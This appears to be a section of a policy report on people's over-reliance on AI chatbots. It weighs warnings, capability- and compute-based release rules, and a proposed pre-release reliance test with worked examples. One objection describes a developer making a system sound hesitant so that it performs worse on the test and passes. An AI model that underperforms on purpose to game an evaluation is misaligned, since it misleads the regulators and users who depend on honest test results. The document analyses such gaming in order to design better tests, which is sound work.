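A warning that applies to every answer gives people no reason to reject one and accept another. It can only make them more or less cautious overall, which helps some users and harms others. Accuracy scores let people treat good systems differently from bad ones, and expressions of doubt let them do the same with individual answers.

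General information about a system can still affect behaviour. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), telling people about values an AI might hold led them to rely on it less when writing. Writers may want to rely less on AI for an essay meant to express their own opinions, but doing so for a routine business letter might just waste time.

### How far results from one session carry over

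Most of these experiments were short. The market experiment took participants about 25 minutes and the Estonian one 24 minutes, and many of the others also measured only immediate effects. Blanchard and colleagues found few studies of people using an organisation's AI adviser in real settings. Because experiments on real products are scarce, regulators lack good evidence on how people respond to a notice they have already seen hundreds of times.

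The effect of a warning probably fades with repetition. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) describes research on warning fatigue, in which people come to treat a familiar warning as background text. It also raises the possibility that users trust a system more because they see its disclaimer as a sign of honesty. Experiment participants have extra reasons to read a notice, since it is new to them and researchers often pay them for their attention.

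For this reason, failures in the laboratory are likely to carry over to ordinary use better than successes. If a warning about flattery barely changes people's judgement when it stays above the chat throughout, a smaller one, which they have stopped reading, is unlikely to do more. A failure may not carry over to people whom the experiment left out, such as a child who thinks an AI companion is human. A notice that works in one session still needs a longer test.

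Experience with the system may also override the message. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, people who had watched the companion video rated language models' cognitive capacities at 5.83 if they had not yet used Theta's answers, and 5.41 if they had. Theta contradicted itself half the time, which gave people an obvious reason to lower their opinion. A real chatbot that is usually right might have the opposite effect, because its good answers could make its warning seem less necessary.

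Participants in the market experiment learned after each decision whether they had chosen correctly, yet their estimates of how many systems were lemons did not significantly improve. Users of real chatbots often get no such feedback, so they may learn even more slowly.

Longer experiments are feasible. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on an experiment that followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks to study chatbots and loneliness. The experiment did not test notices, but a similar trial could randomly vary the wording and timing of reminders and track both dependence and distress. Companies could similarly test general warnings by showing different versions to different users and measuring whether users catch more errors after several weeks, when the notice is no longer new.

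## Testing user reliance before release, compared with testing capability alone

Companies could run experiments on how people rely on a new AI system before releasing it, while the system is still easy to change. The rules that now govern the release of the most powerful general-purpose models don't require such experiments. They depend on what a model can do, or on the scale of the model and its developer.

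### Rules based on capability and scale

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities. President Trump's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to create a classified benchmark of such abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points out that the order rejects an "FDA for AI" while building the kind of benchmark that a mandatory system would need.

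Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company switched off both models for every customer to comply. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood the government's concern to be a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

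The government lifted the restrictions at the end of June (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). By then OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reports that OpenAI received clearance for a broad launch in July. It argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because other developers have seen what happened to Anthropic. The White House finalised the framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret in October, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers.

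Other laws use scale to decide which AI developers or models to regulate. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties on large developers from January 2027. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model and reduce those risks. The European Commission can also apply this designation to a model below the threshold. Its criteria include the number of users but not users' beliefs about the model.

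The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure, and developers know the figure before training starts. But Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes it as "a screen, not a definition of risk". A developer can arrange training to stay under a computing limit, and inexpensive further training can change what a model does without crossing that limit.

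Both kinds of rule suit hacking or help with building weapons, because these harms don't depend on the user misjudging the model. If anything, an attacker who overestimates the model is more likely to fail. The danger mostly rises with capability, so a regulator can set a capability threshold and examine every model above it more closely.

Harm from misperception does not rise steadily with capability. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but people may give it more work and check less of its output. A cheap homework helper would fall below every threshold described above, yet in Qi and Wang's model, overrating a weak system can do more damage than overrating a strong one.

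### How a reliance test could work

None of these rules measures whether people rely on a system when they should. The test proposed below is based on the earlier cases, mainly the FDA's studies of medicine labels and devices and Euro NCAP's grades for assisted driving, and on the experiments on chatbot users.

1. The company samples the tasks people bring to its chatbot, using records of real conversations with personal details removed. It adds extra tasks from areas where a mistake could do serious harm.
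2. It recruits people who resemble its users, including people with limited literacy, and gives them the finished product under its real name. For each task they decide whether to act on the answer, check it first or do without it.
3. Independent experts score the outcomes. For a factual question, they can do this immediately. For advice, Ibrahim and colleagues note that the consequences may take days or weeks to appear.
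4. The regulator weighs errors by their stakes, using the gains and losses of the threshold model, and fixes these weights before anyone sees the results.
5. It also sets a limit in advance. For example, a new release might have to do at least as well overall as the previous one, without falling below a minimum on any group of high-stakes tasks. The minimum would prevent good recipe ideas from making up for wrong medicine doses, much as Euro NCAP's balance principle prevents strong technology from making up for poor driver engagement.
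6. If the release misses the limit, the company first changes how the system behaves or how the interface presents its answers. A medical chatbot could ask about symptoms the user has not mentioned. Labels come last, for the problems that remain.
7. The company repeats the test after updates that could affect reliance, and monitors use in between.

User reliance is difficult to test on accurate systems because they make few mistakes. A chatbot that is right 99% of the time makes only about ten errors in 1,000 tasks, too few to show reliably whether people notice them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest controlled studies with planted errors, which would provide enough errors to measure this. However, people might spot planted errors more easily than natural ones, so testers should copy mistakes the system has made.

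*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022) recommends that each participant try most of the systems under comparison if the sample is small, because individuals differ so much. The researchers should then randomise the order, since using one system can affect how people treat the next. With a large sample, each person can use just one system. The paper also warns that a system's speed affects what people think of it, so a test on unusually fast computers could give the wrong result.

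### Published proposals that resemble it

The closest published precursor is *Rel-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024). Participants played a trivia game in which an AI agent began to answer a question with a phrase such as "I'm certain it's...". They could rely on the agent or say they would look up the answer later. They gained points for relying on a right answer, lost points for a wrong one, and scored zero for looking it up. The researchers urge companies to test their own products this way before public release.

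In one study, people's reliance on an agent depended on more than the confidence it expressed. Adding "I'm happy to help!" to an answer raised reliance by just under 3%, although the phrase gave no information about the answer's accuracy. People also relied less on a moderately confident statement from an agent that usually sounded very confident than on one from an agent that usually sounded unsure. Two systems that express doubt in the same words could therefore perform differently in a reliance test.

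The game isolates the effect of wording because participants never saw the agent's actual answer. Each of the three experiments had 50 participants, and their scores did not affect their pay. A test for approval would have to show complete answers, give participants a more realistic incentive to decide correctly, and penalize more serious errors more heavily.

*Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) criticises current evaluations for judging single answers, assuming one "universal" user, and measuring what a model produces instead of how it affects people. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) accounts for both the model and its users by multiplying how often a model is overconfident by how often people rely on confident wording. The result was nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model.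 But this measure counts only the risk of following errors, so a system that nobody relied on would get a perfect score.

A benchmark can also list "overreliance" among its measures without observing any reliance. *WildSEEK* (2026) checks whether a model's guidance includes suitable disclaimers and suggestions to see a professional. This check is easy to repeat for every update, and a referral may be good advice. But the experiments on general warnings give little reason to think that users rely more sensibly on a model that scores high on this measure.

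### A more accurate release that may do worse

Suppose a company tests two releases of a chatbot on 1,000 tasks each. A right answer is worth 1 to a user who relies on it, and any answer the user doesn't rely on is worth 0. The net value is the number of right answers users relied on, minus the number of wrong answers they relied on multiplied by the loss per error. All the figures are invented.

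| | Old release | New release |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Answers users relied on | 500 | 950 |
| Of these, right | 475 | 874 |
| Of these, wrong | 25 | 76 |
| Net value if an error loses 9 | 250 | 190 |
| Net value if an error loses 5 | 350 | 494 |

The new release is more accurate, but it is better for users only if an error loses them less than about 7.8 times what a right answer gains them. Above that ratio, the earlier release is better. Testing capability alone cannot show which release is better for users, because accuracy does not depend on how much an error loses.

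Users of the old release were cautious and fairly good at spotting errors. They accepted 59% of its right answers but only 12.5% of its wrong ones. Users of the new release accepted 97% of the right answers and 76% of the wrong ones. As a result, 8% of the answers they accepted were wrong, compared with 5% for users of the old release.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) helps diagnose such results by separating two losses, one from relying on AI too much or too little and the other from failing to tell when the AI is the better guide. The paper's ideal user has only the information that real users see, but this example uses one who can spot every error, which simplifies the arithmetic. That user would gain 900 from the new release. Anyone who accepted 950 answers would accept at least 50 wrong ones and, at a loss of 9 per error, gain at most 450. Relying too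 much therefore accounts for 450 of the shortfall, and misjudging which answers to accept accounts for the other 260. With the old release, users lost 300 by relying too little and 250 by misjudging which answers to accept.

If the company changed the interface so that users caught just seven of the 76 errors they had accepted, the new release would be worth 253 at the higher stakes, slightly more than the old one. A large improvement in accuracy could also reverse the ranking, even if users' habits stayed the same. If they still accepted 950 answers but only 38 were wrong, the net value would be 570.

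The result at the higher stakes also shows why such tests need to be large. If each set of 1,000 tasks is an independent random sample, a difference of 60 could easily be due to chance, and a regulator that blocked the new release because of it would be acting on very weak evidence. The company would need about 10,000 tasks for each release before the same difference per task became statistically significant. At the lower stakes, the new release's lead of 144 is already significant with 1,000 tasks.

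### What approval can do when beliefs differ

A developer may expect users to catch most errors while a regulator expects them to miss many. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) analyses how to regulate AI when developers and the rest of society disagree about its harms. In its economic model, a developer chooses how innovative to make a system. A more innovative system is more useful, but its harms are less certain. The developer can release the system to a small group (beta testing) before deciding whether to release it to everyone.

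Let *u* be the value of the system to one user, *I* the expected harm to that user, and *E* the expected harm that each user causes to every person in society. With *N* households and one developer, a full release benefits society if

*u* − *I* ≥ (*N* + 1) × *E*.

The developer considers only its own share of the harm to society and releases the system if *u* − *I* ≥ *E*. It accounts for *I* because users who expect the system to harm them will pay less for it.

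That changes if users overlook the harm, because they will then pay the full *u*, and the developer releases the system whenever *u* ≥ *E*. Economists call a harm that people do to themselves by mistake an internality, and over-reliance is an example. Suppose an assistant is worth 10 to each user, causes them 12 in harm through mistakes they don't foresee, and harms nobody else. The developer can still sell it for 10, although users would be worse off even if it were free. This can happen even when the developer is no more optimistic than the regulator, because it may know about the harm and still have no financial reason to prevent it.

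Taxes or liability could correct these incentives in theory. But when beliefs differ, the right tax depends on what the developer expects. A pessimistic developer is already cautious and needs a lower tax, so every developer would gain by pretending to be pessimistic. Liability works poorly if the damage exceeds what the developer can pay.

Approval avoids the first problem because the regulator can act on its own estimate of the harm without knowing the developer's. In the model, once a system exists, the regulator requires testing and permits release exactly when it believes society would benefit. A reliance test would help the regulator measure *I* instead of guessing it.

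Approval does not control what companies choose to build, so a developer may still make a riskier system than society would want. A regulator could threaten to reject every system that exceeds the ideal level of risk, but the threat is not credible. Once a company has built a system that would do more good than harm, the regulator has good reason to approve it.

Testing before release can also allow more ambitious innovation. In one numerical example, an unregulated developer chooses an innovation level of 0.6. A planner who cares about everyone, but has to release the system to the whole population at once, chooses 0.16. If the planner can test first, it chooses 10.7. The more ambitious system has only a 10% chance of proving harmless, but the planner is willing to try it because it can withhold the system the other 90% of the time.

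The model only partly captures user misperception. Its analysis of disagreement assumes that users share the regulator's beliefs, and its analysis of internalities assumes that they ignore the harm completely. It also leaves out people who would benefit from AI but wrongly avoid it, and it treats the regulator's beliefs as the standard even though regulators can be wrong.

### Objections and replies

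Beliefs about AI shift quickly, so results from a June test might not reflect how people behave in December. This is a good reason to make approval temporary and repeat the test. Beliefs may still change more slowly than the systems do. Zhou and colleagues cite two studies in which people who had used an overconfident system kept making poor decisions about when to rely on it, even after it began to express the right amount of confidence. A company that improves its chatbot therefore can't assume that existing users will adjust, so the test should include both existing and new users.

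No sample of tasks can cover everything people do with a general-purpose system. A use that accounts for one task in 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of 1,000. Capability tests have the same limitation, and they also leave out how users choose tasks. Vafa and colleagues showed that this choice can depend on the model. Oversampling dangerous tasks and letting some participants bring their own would help. Even so, passing the test could show only that people relied on the system reasonably well for the kinds of task tested. A company that advertised the result as proof of general safety would create a new misperception.

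Companies might also try to pass by making a good system look weak, which would work if regulators limited only the number of errors people followed. In the example, suppose the new release sounded so hesitant that people relied on only 100 of its answers, 8 of them wrong. They would follow far fewer errors, but with a loss of 9 per error, the net value would fall from 190 to 20. Counting forgone benefits removes most of the reward for this tactic, but not all of it, because users are better off avoiding the system when errors do enough harm. With 8% of accepted answers wrong, that point comes when an error loses more than 11.5 times what a right answer gains.

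A harder problem is that the test could penalise useful systems. In the example, people use 399 more right answers with the new release. If a regulator assumed a loss of 9 when the true loss was 5, it would reject a release that would have made users better off by 144 for every 1,000 tasks. Regulators could reduce this risk by publishing results for a range of stakes and by treating a narrow failure as a reason to improve the product before considering a ban. They should also compare the system with what people would otherwise use, as the FDA did with Opill.

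The example shows that a big enough gain in accuracy can outweigh careless reliance, and some people expect better AI to eliminate the problem entirely. Ibrahim and colleagues reply that the remaining errors become harder to detect as answers become more convincing. Both effects can occur together, and the test would measure which is larger for a particular release.

Adults may also reasonably choose their own risks. Someone who knows that a chatbot gets one answer in ten wrong may still prefer it to an hour of reading. A test can separate this choice from a mistake by telling a random half of the participants the true error rate for each kind of task. If the informed group relies on the system as much as the others do, most people are probably accepting the risk, provided that group noticed and understood the error rates. If the informed group relies on it much less, the others were acting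 on a mistaken belief. The case for letting users choose is weaker when the user is a child, or when errors would harm someone else, such as a doctor's patient.

Finally, the cost could favour large firms. Suppose 1,000 people each spend a total of half an hour on ten tasks at $15 an hour, and experts earning $60 an hour spend ten minutes grading each of the 10,000 answers. That comes to $107,500 before design, recruitment and analysis. The expense would be trivial for OpenAI, but a start-up that had to repeat the test for monthly updates would spend about $1.3 million a year. In the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, the center's innovation policy director, Kristian Stout, raises a similar concern about the June order. He fears that even voluntary federal review could become gatekeeping that favours established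 companies.

A government could lower these costs by maintaining a shared bank of tasks and a panel of participants, much as the FDA wrote and tested a naloxone label that every manufacturer could use. It would have to keep some tasks secret and replace them regularly so that developers could not train their systems to pass. Exempting products with few users would also help small firms, but some of the least reliable chatbots would go untested. Guerreiro and colleagues expect testing and approval to require substantial public spending on computing and expertise in any case.

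### Lighter options

A government that finds these objections persuasive could still require less than full approval.

| Option | What the company would do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published results | Run the reliance test and publish the outcome, with no pass mark | Users who never see the results, and poor systems whose makers release them anyway |
| High-stakes tests only | Pass a test for selected uses, such as assessing symptoms | Small errors in everyday tasks, and dangerous uses missing from the list |
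| Monitoring after release | Study a sample of users and report serious problems | Harm that occurs before anyone detects a pattern |
| Full approval | Pass a broad test before release | Uses outside the sample, at the highest cost and with the longest delay |

Published results would probably influence hospitals, schools and journalists more than people who open a chatbot at home. Publishing them could still be worthwhile, since Euro NCAP's grades appear to have led some carmakers to improve their systems. In the United States, a rule requiring publication would have to respect the First Amendment's limits on compelled speech.

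Testing only high-stakes uses would shorten the list of tasks and make scoring easier. Doctors can agree on whether a description of symptoms calls for an ambulance more readily than people can agree on how much a good birthday toast is worth. But a company might block a tested use to avoid the expense, and people who would have benefited would lose access. A regulator could count such refusals in the test as lost benefits.

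Monitoring is the cheapest way to learn how people rely on a system over months. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) identifies five patterns of behaviour in records of chatbot use that correspond to measured over-reliance. The study presents this as a first step towards detecting over-reliance as it happens. Companies already hold the necessary records, but analysing them raises privacy questions. A pattern that indicates over-reliance in one kind of task may be harmless in another.

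There is also an economic case for releasing a system first and learning from its use. Guerreiro and colleagues cite work by Joshua Gans showing that faster adoption can be best when society learns about harms through use and can reverse course. Releasing a chatbot is easier to reverse than releasing most products. A medicine maker has to recover its product from pharmacies and homes, whereas Anthropic began disabling two models on the day it received the government's order. But withdrawing a chatbot does not undo the harm if a user has already delayed going to hospital, so the case for testing first is stronger where one mistake can cause permanent harm.

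The government's existing 30-day window would be long enough for a one-session reliance study but too short to follow people for months. It would also cover the wrong products, because agencies choose models for that process by their hacking ability, and a chatbot that is harmless to computer networks can still give someone with chest pain the wrong advice.
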